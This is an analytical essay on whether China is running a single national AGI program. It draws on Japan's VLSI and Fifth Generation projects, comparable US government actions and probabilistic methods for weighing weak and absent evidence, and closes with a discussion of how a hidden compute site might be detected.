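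Other projects also helped. The telephone company NTT had started its own VLSI project in 1975 with NEC, Hitachi and Fujitsu. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan credits NTT's project with leading development of the memory technology that became the industry's mainstay. NEC's strength in memory chips dates back to a computer project that MITI began in 1966.

The VLSI project's exact share of the credit will stay uncertain, because nobody can know how the 1970s would have gone without it. Most plausibly, it sped up companies that were already close behind the leaders. A new generation of memory chips arrived about every three years, so reaching the market a year earlier could be worth a great deal.

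American chipmakers called the VLSI project unfair, and they kept complaining after MITI promised in January 1980 to license the patents to American companies. The chairman of Texas Instruments, however, said that his company could afford to spend as much on research by itself, and did. Although the sum was modest even for one large American company, the project's reputation grew along with Japan's exports, and foreigners judged MITI's next project by it.

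### The Fifth Generation project

MITI presented its plans for "fifth generation" computers at an international conference in Tokyo in October 1981, and work began the following April. The machines were supposed to understand spoken instructions, reason as people do and explain how they reached their conclusions.

The researchers chose logic programming, in which a person gives the computer facts and rules and the computer finds the steps, instead of the person writing them out as in ordinary programming. For example, a programmer might enter the facts that Tokyo is in Japan and that Japan is in Asia, along with the rule that if A is in B and B is in C, then A is in C. If asked whether Tokyo is in Asia, the computer would apply the rule to the two facts and answer yes, a step called a logical inference.

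A useful system, such as one that diagnoses diseases, might need thousands of rules, and the computer might have to try a huge number of combinations to find one that worked. The project therefore planned a machine with 1,000 processors to try many combinations at once.

MITI set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in Tokyo for the work, with Kazuhiro Fuchi from a government laboratory as its head. Eight electronics companies lent it researchers. ICOT had about 50 researchers in 1985 and about 100 by the end of 1990.

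The Fifth Generation project spent about 54 billion yen in its first ten years, all of it from the government. MITI had expected the companies to match its money, but they only sent staff, and the government paid for them too. The project spent an average of 5.4 billion yen a year, less than the 7.5 billion a year that the government had lent to the VLSI project.

The usual dollar figure for the Fifth Generation project makes it look larger than it seemed at the time. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, gives $417 million, converted at 130 yen to the dollar. At the rate of 243 that Sakakibara used in 1983, the same sum is about $223 million.

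Only the company that agreed to build the hardware showed much interest, according to a study that Ray cites. The others were probably unenthusiastic because the work was risky and had no obvious product at the end. NEC was officially a keen member, but its equipment at the 1992 exhibition carried no company logo. A Japanese business magazine explained that NEC didn't want the public to connect it with the project.

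The three largest machines on show that year had 256 processors each instead of 1,000. MITI extended the project twice, partly so that researchers could rewrite its programs for ordinary computers. Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* reprints a June 1992 *New York Times* report that the government was offering the software free to anyone, including foreigners. ICOT had also kept to its original plan while the field moved on, and its research agenda did not include neural networks, the approach behind today's leading AI models.

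Some of the scientists who evaluated the project were kinder. Shapiro (1992), who had believed in logic programming from the start, wrote that ICOT had met its technological goals but had not shown that its approach was better than others. He also described the evaluation workshop as a campaign in which one foreign supporter after another urged MITI officials to continue ICOT, so these reviews deserve some skepticism. *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project*, another 1992 evaluation, pointed out that most of the software ran only on the project's own hardware, which kept other researchers from using it.

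Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, reject the charge of commercial failure, arguing that the aim was basic research for the whole world and never Japanese competitiveness. Although such a defense is easy to make after a disappointment, earlier evidence supports part of it. About ten years before, Shapiro wrote that Japan wanted to do original research, share the results and refute the accusation that it only exploited other countries' ideas.

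### The alarm abroad

The best-known warning was *The Fifth Generation*, a 1983 book by Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, and the science writer Pamela McCorduck. They argued that knowledge was becoming the main source of national wealth, and that Japan, which had few natural resources, had to build a knowledge industry. They predicted that if its AI project succeeded, Japan would become the world's dominant industrial power, and the United States might become "the first great postindustrial agrarian society". They called for a large American project in response.

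*Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey 2018), a history of American AI research, argues that Feigenbaum used the Japanese project to revive AI funding, which the US military had cut sharply in the 1970s. Feigenbaum had pioneered expert systems, programs that apply the rules a human specialist would use, and the Japanese plan drew loosely on his work. After praising the project as an invited speaker in Tokyo in 1981, he toured American computer science departments at his own expense to warn about it. His interest in the funding was a good reason to check his claims against the project's budget, though it doesn't prove them wrong.

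Many officials shared the alarm. *Fifth Generation Computing*, a 1984 Canadian government report, suggested that Japan could come to control an enormous market and observed that other countries already felt compelled to respond. Ray cites a count of about 20 national programs that followed the Japanese announcement. The table compares the best-known ones with the project that prompted them.

| Program | Start | Planned length | Budget | Who paid |
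|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation, Japan | 1982 | 10 years | 54 billion yen ($223 million to $417 million) | The government |
| Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), United States | 1982 | Permanent | Contributions from members | A group of 13 companies |
| Strategic Computing Initiative, United States | 1983 | 10 years | $1 billion | The Defense Department |
| Alvey Programme, Britain | 1983 | 5 years | £350 million (about $500 million) | The government (£200 million) and companies |
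| ESPRIT, European Community | 1984 | 5 years | $1.5 billion | The Community and companies |

The Western programs other than MCC cost about $3 billion, 7 to 13 times as much as the Fifth Generation, depending on the exchange rate. The comparison is a little unfair because the Western programs covered more fields. ESPRIT, for example, also paid for work on chips and factory automation. Some of this research would probably have gone ahead without Japan.

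The book also gets too much blame. Garvey presents MCC as a response that came within months of it, but the companies founded MCC in 1982, before the book appeared. Alvey also grew out of the 1981 announcement. British officials had hoped to work with Japan, but came to think it mainly wanted access to Britain's AI researchers. Donald Michie, one of those researchers, compared working with Japan to cooperating with a vacuum cleaner. Feigenbaum and McCorduck may have helped justify the Strategic Computing Initiative and ESPRIT, but the alarm was already widespread when they wrote.

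The Western governments also misunderstood the earlier success they were trying to copy. Ray, who helped evaluate Alvey, found that its planners expected companies and universities to share much of their knowledge. But the VLSI companies had done most of their work separately and kept what they learned about products to themselves. Alvey built useful links between British companies and universities, but the British industry lost market share during the program, and foreign owners bought all or part of major firms.

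### What an observer could have known in 1983

In 1983 nobody could know that the Fifth Generation project would miss its target of 1,000 processors. But an observer could have used public information to check for most of the signs of a single program, such as one authority and the transfer of people.

| Mark of a single program | Fifth Generation project in 1983 | How an outsider could find out |
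|---|---|---|
| An authority that can overrule companies | MITI had tried to merge the computer makers and failed | Japanese newspapers |
| A large share of national research | About 40 scientists and $40 million a year | *Fortune*, October 1982 |
| Transfer of the best people | Engineers under 35, on loan for three years | A visit to ICOT |
| Closure of rival work | The companies kept developing and selling their own computers | Their product announcements |
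| Secrecy | An international conference and an invitation to foreign organizations | The conference |

The project's small size was the strongest reason not to be alarmed. Sakakibara took the staff and budget figures from a *Fortune* article headlined "Here Comes Computer Inc.", so readers worried by the headline could find figures that should have reassured them in the same article. The article's figure of $40 million a year was, if anything, too high, since the ten-year average comes to about $22 million at the exchange rate of the time.

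National totals for computer research in 1983 are hard to find, but the project's budget can be compared with the industry's output. Japan produced $7.2 billion of computers in 1982, according to *Foreign Information Technology Research and Development*, a chapter of a 1985 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. The project's reported budget was less than 0.6% of that. According to one Japanese press report, Bell Laboratories had committed 1,500 people and $117 million to VLSI alone.

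The project was due to grow, however, so its small start did not rule out a crash program. The Manhattan Project had also started small. An observer in 1983 should have planned to check again in a few years, and would then have found about 50 researchers, whereas a crash program would have had thousands.

The quality of the staff was harder to judge. Their youth meant little, since most of the VLSI researchers had also been under 40. Their research topics mattered more. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, visited ICOT and asked who was studying common sense, the everyday knowledge that a reasoning machine would need. He was told that no one was, according to his 1983 *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck*. McCarthy may have given common sense too much weight because it was his own specialty, but the project had listed it among its goals.

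McCarthy called the Fifth Generation project "a tiny part" of Japan's computer effort. He expected the engineers to succeed in building parallel machines, but doubted that anyone could schedule the scientific discoveries needed for intelligent ones. He was slightly too optimistic about the hardware, but right to doubt that the discoveries could be scheduled. Joseph Weizenbaum, another AI researcher who reviewed the book that year, noted that leading Americans had made almost the same promises in 1958.

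The project's stated goals, MITI's reputation and the sight of rival companies working together misled people. The goals expressed MITI's hopes but gave it no power over the companies. MITI's reputation came mainly from chips and mainframe computers, where the companies could see what they would sell.

Joint research was also common in Japan. About forty research associations were receiving MITI subsidies when the VLSI project began, so forming another was weak evidence of anything unusual. The VLSI project was the only one with a shared laboratory. After 1980, however, MITI set up central institutes for projects on optical electronics and supercomputer parts. Ray cites two American scholars who explain that companies accepted closer cooperation in these projects because fewer of their commercial secrets were at stake.

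Japanese companies were willing to share work on the Fifth Generation project partly because they didn't expect to sell the results soon. Foreign observers therefore drew nearly the opposite of the right conclusion when they took the shared laboratory as a sign of how important the project was to Japanese industry. An observer who hears that Chinese labs have sent staff to a joint institute should ask whether the labs are also sharing the models they sell.

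### Why pooled projects still matter

The same test, applied to the VLSI project in 1976, would also have shown no single program. MITI couldn't merge the companies, the engineers were only on loan, and five rivals went on competing. That result would have been correct, but an American chipmaker who concluded from it that the project was harmless would have made an expensive mistake. Many people expected the project to fail because the technology was difficult and they doubted the companies would cooperate.

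Whether a state directs its companies is a separate question from whether its support strengthens them. China's subsidies, cheap electricity and guaranteed customers for domestic chips could help its labs overtake American ones even if China has no national AGI program.

The two Japanese projects also suggest when pooling is likely to work. Ray attributes much of the VLSI project's success to a clear target, because American companies had already shown where the technology was going. Once Japan had caught up, nobody knew which way to go next, and MITI bet on logic programming. A Chinese lab trying to match the best American model is closer to the position of the VLSI companies, while a government choosing one route to AGI would be closer to that of MITI in 1982.

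Japan itself may have drawn too strong a lesson from the VLSI project's success. When its chip industry slumped in the 1990s, the government launched "an armada of projects" that copied the VLSI model (Fujimura 2009, *Semiconductor Consortia in Japan*), but Japan's share of the world chip market kept falling.

*“AI for Social Good” and the First AI Arms Race* (Garvey, 2020) draws policy lessons from the Fifth Generation for the rivalry between the United States and China. The comparison is useful for judging foreign alarm but a poor guide to how well Chinese AI will do. The Japanese companies saw little commercial use for logic machines and left the government to pay, whereas Chinese companies already sell the kind of models they are trying to improve and spend large amounts of their own money on them.

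The Chinese government can also do things MITI could not. Japanese computer makers refused MITI's request to merge and stayed in business independently. China's regulators stopped Ant's share sale and undid Meta's purchase of Manus. The Japanese companies' refusal is therefore weak evidence that Chinese labs could refuse a similar request.

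## The same signs in the United States

The United States is a useful check on signs that observers usually collect about China. Its leading AI labs compete openly for customers, and its courts, Congress and stock market would make a government takeover of a lab hard to hide. Yet by December 2026, many of the same signs could be found there. Signs that are common in the United States can't be strong evidence that China has a single AGI program.

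### Washington's shares in chip companies

In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy 433.3 million shares of the chipmaker Intel at $20.47 each, or $8.9 billion in total. The purchase gave the government 9.9% of the company and made it Intel's largest single shareholder, as Klaassen (2026) notes in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*. The government had already promised Intel the money. Manufacturing Dive reported that $5.7 billion came from grants not yet paid and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a program that pays for military chips.

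According to Intel's statement, quoted in OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025), the government gets no board seat or special right to information, and it must vote with Intel's board, with limited exceptions. The shares do carry votes, although Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had described them as non-voting a few days earlier.

The US government's share of Intel is about 25 times as large as the Chinese AI fund's share of DeepSeek, but the fund seems to have more freedom in how it votes its shares. Graylin and colleagues describe DeepSeek as "partially state-owned", and by that standard Intel is too.

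The deal does restrict Intel in one way, by discouraging it from selling its factories. According to CRN's *Intel's US Equity Deal*, the government can buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share, but only if Intel's ownership of its factory business falls below 51%. Such a sale would therefore come at the expense of Intel's other shareholders. That helps keep advanced chipmaking American-owned, but it doesn't oblige Intel to make chips for any particular lab.

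Even a majority stake can have an ordinary explanation. During the financial crisis that began in 2008, the government put nearly $50 billion into General Motors for roughly 60% of the company. It was rescuing a carmaker close to bankruptcy, and it later sold the shares at a loss.

After Intel, the federal government took stakes in many more companies. CBS News counted 41 as of December 1, 2026 (*The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*). No agency publishes an official list, according to *Trump's Washington Is Now a Shareholder in 40 Companies* (Ehsan, 2026). In July the Commerce Department signed letters of intent to give seven chip companies $874 million in return for minority stakes (Nazzaro, 2026, *Commerce Department quietly announces 7 new equity stakes in private companies*). It had earlier agreed to invest $150 million in xLight, a startup developing lasers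 for chipmaking.

Klaassen calls these stakes bids for control because the government isn't rescuing the companies and has no plan to sell its shares. But the industries she names are chips, critical minerals, quantum computers and nuclear energy, not AI labs. In June, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) raised that possibility, but six months later the government had no publicly known stake in a frontier lab.

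A stake in Nvidia could matter more, because so many labs depend on its chips. Trump said on November 24 that he had thought about asking for one, but he had not yet raised it with the company (Faisal, 2026, *Trump Is Seriously Considering a US Government Stake in Nvidia, Semafor Reports*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has warned against the idea (Charles, 2026, *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It*). If a deal follows, any terms about which customers get chips first would be more informative than the size of the stake.

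### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission looks much more like a national program. Trump launched it by executive order on November 24, 2025. The order, the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The Energy Department was to combine its supercomputers, cloud computing and federal scientific data in one platform, where scientists could train models and run AI agents. Within a month, 24 organizations had signed memorandums of understanding with the department. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Microsoft and Nvidia among them.

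The rest of the order is much less alarming. The goal is to apply AI to scientific problems in fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology and critical materials, and the text never mentions AGI. Companies take part through agreements that must protect their trade secrets. In seven places, the order makes the work depend on money from Congress, whereas the leaders of the Manhattan Project hid their spending from most of Congress.

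So far Congress has been reluctant to pay. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that both chambers rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and that a Senate draft in November allowed about $468 million for Genesis work. The mission's director, Darío Gil, told her that a lack of funding was limiting its impact.

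Other agencies have offered more. In July, the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) reported commitments of over $5 billion from more than 15 of them. That is about a sixteenth of what Microsoft alone spent in 2025, and some of it may not be new money. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, writes that the mission began without extra funding and that a $293 million grant round in March wasn't new investment either. According to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026), Gil disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis.

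By its first anniversary, the Genesis Mission had 297 research projects at 369 institutions, and companies and other partners had promised $2.5 billion in computing and AI tools, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) reported that the department had demonstrated the mission's platform in July after several delays.

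The first new supercomputer, Lux, is at Oak Ridge, a former Manhattan Project site in Tennessee. In November it ranked 14th on the TOP500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers (Roach, 2026, *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*). Lockwood says it has about 10,000 AI chips and calls that number modest. Each chip is rated at about 2.5 petaflops, so at 30% utilization Lux would need more than four years for a training run of 10²⁷ operations.

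A keyword search would make Genesis look far more ambitious than it is. The Energy Department now calls AI "Super Intelligence", or SI, and describes Lux as its first SI supercomputer. One of its SI projects simulates the electric grid, and another helps with licensing nuclear plants. A Chinese analyst who translated these announcements literally could conclude that the United States was building superintelligence in its national laboratories.

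### Six rivals sign an accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The companies promised voluntary internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Each company agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by December 31. Control standards and board reviews are to follow in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

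Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force. The American companies have only agreed to check their own models, and the published commitments don't require them to share researchers, chips or model weights. A company that misses the deadline faces no penalty (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Yet if China's intelligence chief gave Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek a joint deadline, many foreign analysts would take it as a sign that the state was taking command.

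Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding. That would give officials real power over the labs, but banks and airlines must also follow safety rules, and they still compete with one another.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The government put much more pressure on Anthropic. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

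Courts have disagreed about whether the government can do this. According to a November 2026 summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a federal court in California found in August that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

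The US government can punish a lab for refusing its terms, but the designation did not take away Anthropic's chips, reassign its researchers or stop it from training models. Anthropic signed the accord four days after losing the appeal. A government running a single program would have more reason to force a leading lab into government work than to label it a risk to the military's suppliers.

### The call for an AGI program, and how Beijing might read it

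The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the clearest American call for a single program. In November 2024 it recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like" program to reach AGI, with multiyear contracts for leading AI and cloud companies. It also wanted the Defense Department to give AI-related orders a "DX" rating, the department's highest priority and the modern counterpart of the Manhattan Project's AAA rating.

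Two years later, Congress is not known to have created any such program. The Commission can't fund one or give orders to companies, and a Chinese analyst who didn't know this could easily mistake its advice for policy. Foreign readers can make the same mistake when a Chinese ministry's think tank or a Party journal writes about AGI.

The evidence behind the recommendation was also thin on one important point, whether China was racing toward AGI. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that it was. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* found nothing in the roughly 800-page report to support him, though it did not rule out that he was right.

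A public American program might have helped make the claim true. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, asked people during a two-week visit to China what might make the country take AGI more seriously. Most didn't know, but one suggestion was that a prominent, state-led American project would do it fastest, especially if its stated goal was American dominance. Todd concluded that calls for a Manhattan Project could defeat their own purpose. His evidence is a few conversations, which can't show how China's leaders would react.

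Genesis was prominent and state-led, and Trump's order described a race for "global technology dominance", but at least one Chinese specialist was not very alarmed. Li (2025), at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank, wrote in *America's Genesis Mission* that the mission was clearly aimed at China but that the Manhattan Project comparison was little more than a political rallying point. He argued that the bomb's builders had specific engineering problems to solve, while AI develops along many unpredictable paths. He also doubted that agencies, universities and technology companies would share their most valuable data.

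Li got the main point right, but he was wrong that the order admits American science is lagging behind China's. He wrote his essay in English for foreign readers, and it may not reflect what officials say in private. The Five-Year Plan that followed in March 2026 contains less than half a sentence on AGI, so there is little public sign that Genesis provoked the reaction Todd described. But officials had probably drafted much of the plan before Trump signed the order.

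### Scoring the American signs

The table compares each American step with the five marks of the earlier weapons programs.

| American step | Single authority over labs | First claim on scarce inputs | Transfer of people | Closure of rival work | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes in Intel and other companies | No | No | No | No | Little, though there is no official list |
| Genesis Mission | Only over the Energy Department's own labs | Only on federal machines | No known forced moves | No | Some classified data, but public projects |
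| Accord | No, it is voluntary | No | No | No | No |
| Anthropic designation | Officials can punish a refusal | No | No | No, Anthropic kept training models | No, the dispute went to court |
| Commission's proposal (not adopted) | Government contracts with companies | Yes, a DX rating | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

In the United States, the only clear sign of a national AGI program is a proposal that Congress did not adopt. Yet an analyst could truthfully report that the US government owns a tenth of a major chipmaker, is pooling its computing power, compares its effort to the Manhattan Project, has brought six rivals into one agreement and has punished a lab that defied the military. South Korea's public contest for AI developers shows some of the same signs.

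The American case is a reason to reconsider some of the invented probabilities used for China. In the earlier example of a country without a chip shortage, the observer gave pooling a 10% chance under industrial policy. But the US government has pooled federal computing even though American companies can buy the best chips. One country isn't enough to establish the probability, but it suggests that 10% was too low. If the observer raises it to 20%, the likelihood ratio falls from 4 to 2, and seeing pooling raises the estimated probability of a single program from 10% to about 18%, instead of to 31%.

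### Who can refuse

The comparison is imperfect because American companies have more power to refuse their government than Chinese companies do. Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's terms, sued and won in one court. Meta and Manus could not appeal in China, and Jack Ma gave up control of Ant. An American lab that stayed out of the accord would have risked some goodwill and perhaps some contracts. A Chinese lab might not feel free to decline a similar invitation, so a voluntary agreement in China is weaker evidence of free choice.

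American companies aren't entirely free of government pressure either. When Intel agreed to sell the government a 10% stake, it was counting on billions of dollars in grants that the government hadn't yet paid. Intel warned in a filing that the stake reduces other shareholders' voting rights and may limit future deals, according to TechRepublic's *US Government Secures 10% Stake in Intel in an Unprecedented Deal*.

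The difference also affects how much an observer can learn from the absence of a strong sign. An American lab ordered to stop training would probably go to court, and its investors and staff would quickly hear about the order. A Chinese lab might obey and say nothing. In the earlier example, outsiders had a 40% chance of learning about such an order if a single program existed, and hearing of none lowered the estimated probability of a program from 10% to about 6%. If the chance is 80% in the United States and false reports are equally rare, hearing of none there should lower the same 10% estimate to about 2%.

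## Combining the signs into one assessment

Analysts who study the same Chinese events reach opposite conclusions. The Jamestown Foundation (2025) describes a "single, state-directed project", while Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* gives the contrary view in its title. Analysts disagree partly about how much weight each sign deserves, and whether several signs together are stronger evidence than one.

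### The signs side by side

The table covers China as of early December 2026. Where nobody has publicly reported a sign, the last column gives the confidence that it really is absent.

| Sign | Observed? | Strength as evidence of a single program | Best rival explanation | Confidence in the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State funds buy shares in several labs | Yes | Weak | State money is common in Chinese technology | High for the holdings, medium for the terms |
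| Data centers join a national network | Yes | Weak | Idle machines and scarce chips | High |
| State telecom carriers build large AI clusters | Yes | Weak | Their phone business has stopped growing | High |
| Officials influence who gets chips | Yes | Weak | Scarce chips and support for Chinese chipmakers | Medium, because many sources are anonymous |
| Officials restrict travel by lab staff | Yes | Weak | Fear of losing secrets and people | Medium, because the limits are informal |
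| The state makes two frontier labs merge | No | Moderate | Officials want to cut waste | High, because customers and staff would notice |
| The state orders a rival lab to stop training | No | Strong | A data leak or forbidden content | Low, because the lab might obey quietly |
| One lab gets other owners' chips or replaces their tenants | No | Strong | The army or hospitals need the chips | Medium |
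| The state moves top researchers out of private labs | No | Strong | They chose to change jobs | Medium |
| One lab gets state data that its rivals can't have | No | Strong | The lab builds software for the government | Low, because copying data leaves few traces |

The travel limits have grown since the early reports about DeepSeek. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported restrictions on founders, researchers and executives at private AI companies, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) names Alibaba and DeepSeek among the employers. Rules in force since July also restrict sending technical staff to work abroad. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* describes the passport requirement as, in practice, an exit ban without judicial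 review. Like the earlier measures at DeepSeek, these limits keep people in place but don't reassign them.

The table leaves out official statements about AGI because they belong in the starting estimate. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* argues that the Five-Year Plan treats AGI and general-purpose large models as separate tracks, so "general-purpose AI" is no longer a safe translation of the Chinese term. If that is right, it is more likely that the state wants AGI. This wouldn't show that one authority runs the work, and the same article describes the Chinese movement toward AGI as bottom-up.

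### From five weak signs to a percentage

Suppose an observer starts by giving a single program a 5% chance, or odds of 1 to 19, and each of the five observed signs is 1.3 times as likely under a single program as under industrial policy. For example, officials might restrict travel 65% of the time under a single program and 50% of the time under industrial policy. All these numbers are invented.

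If the five signs are independent, the observer multiplies the odds by 1.3 five times:

1/19 × 1.3⁵ ≈ 0.195, or about 16%

If one cause, such as the chip shortage, produced all five, they count as a single sign:

1/19 × 1.3 ≈ 0.068, or about 6%

The observer also has to account for signs that haven't appeared. With the probabilities from the earlier example, not hearing of an order to stop a rival's training multiplies the odds of a national program by 0.6 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.61.

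| How the five signs are related | After the five signs | After hearing of no order |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 16% | 11% |
| Three share a cause, the other two are independent | 10% | 7% |
| All share one cause | 6% | 4% |

The middle row is closest to China's situation. A chip shortage can explain the linked data centers and the rationing, and it helps the carriers find customers for their clusters. But it explains the travel limits poorly and the share purchases only partly.

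An observer who starts at 10% instead of 5% ends at 20% if the signs are independent and 8% if they share one cause. None of these results comes close to even odds, which would require a combined ratio of 19 when starting from 5%. One credible report of an order to stop a rival's training has a ratio of 20, so it would be enough by itself.

### Why a shared cause matters more than the exact ratios

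Multiplying the ratios is correct only if each sign still adds information once the observer knows about the others. Someone who knows that China is short of chips already expects officials to ration them and owners to share idle machines. After seeing the rationing, that observer would hardly be surprised to see the sharing, whether or not there is a program.

Two observers might disagree about whether each ratio should be 1.2 or 1.4. If the signs are independent, a ratio of 1.2 gives an estimate of 12% after all five signs, and 1.4 gives 22%. If the signs share one cause, the estimates are 6% and 7%. Even the higher ratio with a shared cause gives a lower estimate than the lower ratio with independent signs. An observer should therefore spend more time asking what produced the signs than choosing between 1.2 and 1.4.

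Weak signs are also easy to collect. Ten signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.3, would raise a 5% estimate to 42% if the observer treated them as independent. The Star's *China launches super-powered AI science system* (2026) describes one possible sign, an AI system that can do scientific research on its own using China's national supercomputing network. It went into service in December 2025, a month after the United States announced the Genesis Mission. But the system is another use of linked public computers, so an observer who has already counted the pooling of computing power should raise the estimate very little because of it.

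The same mistake can make a program look too unlikely. There are no known orders to stop training, forced transfers, seizures of chips or evictions of tenants. If each of these four absences multiplied the odds by 0.61, the 10% in the middle row would fall to about 2%. But one cause, such as a press that can't report on sensitive projects, could explain all four. In that case the observer should count them as roughly one sign, which gives the 7% in the table.

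Some of the evidence against a program comes from government actions rather than from silence. Beijing kept most of the available Nvidia H200 chips out of the mainland. Suppose it would do this 20% of the time under a single program and 50% under industrial policy. The likelihood ratio is then 0.4, which would reduce the 7% probability of a program to about 3%. A government could refuse good chips just to look uninterested in AGI, but it would give up useful computing power.

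### Experiments with structured methods

Intelligence agencies have a standard technique for problems like this, the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer designed. The analyst makes a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, then rates how consistent each piece is with each hypothesis. After dropping evidence that fits every hypothesis, the analyst counts the inconsistent ratings in each column and favors the hypothesis with the fewest.

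Applied to China, ACH would correctly set aside the share purchases, which fit all four hypotheses. But the method leaves out evidence in favor of a hypothesis and how likely each hypothesis was to begin with. Dhami and colleagues (2019) point out that its results can therefore differ from those of probability theory when the starting probabilities are far from equal. That applies here, where the estimate for a single program is 5%.

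Dhami and colleagues tested ACH on 50 British intelligence analysts, half of whom had been trained in it. The analysts read about a man from an imaginary region with four tribes, which made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. They used 12 clues, such as his languages and clothing, to estimate the probability that he belonged to each tribe.

The trained analysts were no more accurate than the others. Each analyst's four estimates should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 177% with the method and 154% without it. The trained group was much better at recognizing which clues were useful, but this didn't improve its final estimates. In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2023) then tested the method on evidence of doubtful reliability, which is closer to anonymous reports about SMIC, and again found no advantage.

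Simple arithmetic on the finished estimates helped more. When the researchers adjusted each British analyst's estimates to add up to 100%, the average error fell by 35%. Averaging the adjusted estimates of all 50 analysts brought the total reduction to 61%, and averaging groups of two or three gave most of the added benefit. These analysts had worked for only 14 months on average and the puzzle was artificial, so the results may not apply fully to someone who has studied China for decades.

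Probabilities that add up to more than 100% are easy to correct. Suppose an observer assigns 20% to a single program, 30% to a parallel program, 60% to industrial policy and 40% to a response to scarcity, for a total of 150%. Part of the excess may come from overlap, since a country can have both an industrial policy and a shortage, so the observer should first re-estimate how likely each one is to be the main explanation. If the estimates don't change, dividing each by 1.5 gives 13%, 20%, 40% and 27%. Two colleagues should then do the same without seeing these figures, and the three can average their results.

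### What a secret program could hide

A government that wanted to hide a program would avoid visible steps, such as forcing two famous labs to merge, so the absence of those steps would be weaker evidence against a program. If outsiders had only a 10% chance of hearing about an order to stop training, rather than the 40% assumed earlier, hearing of none would multiply the odds of a program by 0.92. The estimate in the middle row would stay at about 10% instead of falling to 7%.

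Secrecy also weakens the evidence for a program. The national computing network and DeepSeek's investors are public knowledge, so they provide little evidence of a project designed to stay hidden. Someone who believes in a perfectly hidden program is relying almost entirely on the starting estimate.

Much AI research would be easy to hide. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers it harder to detect than past weapons programs, because only chips and data centers have a notable physical presence. It cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the new techniques in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Officials could also secretly give orders by telephone, copy a database or attach conditions to an investment.

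A large training run is much harder to hide. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude that satellite images can usually reveal a site with 10,000 H100s or more, mainly by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 would be far too slow for a training run of 10²⁷ operations. One with 100,000 could finish in about a year at 30% utilization, but it would draw around 130 megawatts, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025). A state could keep that demand off the public grid by generating its own power.

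Koopmanschap and Barten think a site of 100,000 H100s would be difficult to conceal, but they can't rule one out. Their 10,000-chip threshold comes from a single analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies may do better. There could be enough untraced chips to supply such a site. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, researchers had traced 15.7 million to particular companies, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million to remain unaccounted for after further work. That million is an upper limit on what a hidden project could use, and many of those chips probably belong to small companies that nobody has looked into.

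Splitting the work among many small sites would make each one harder to find. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) notes that such a network would probably need many accomplices, any of whom could reveal it.

A program might not need to hide its buildings, because China has dozens of sites with more than 10,000 chips and satellite images don't show who the customer is. The easiest plan would be to rent an ordinary-looking data center and keep the tenant's name secret. Outsiders could still notice higher rental prices or complaints from displaced tenants.

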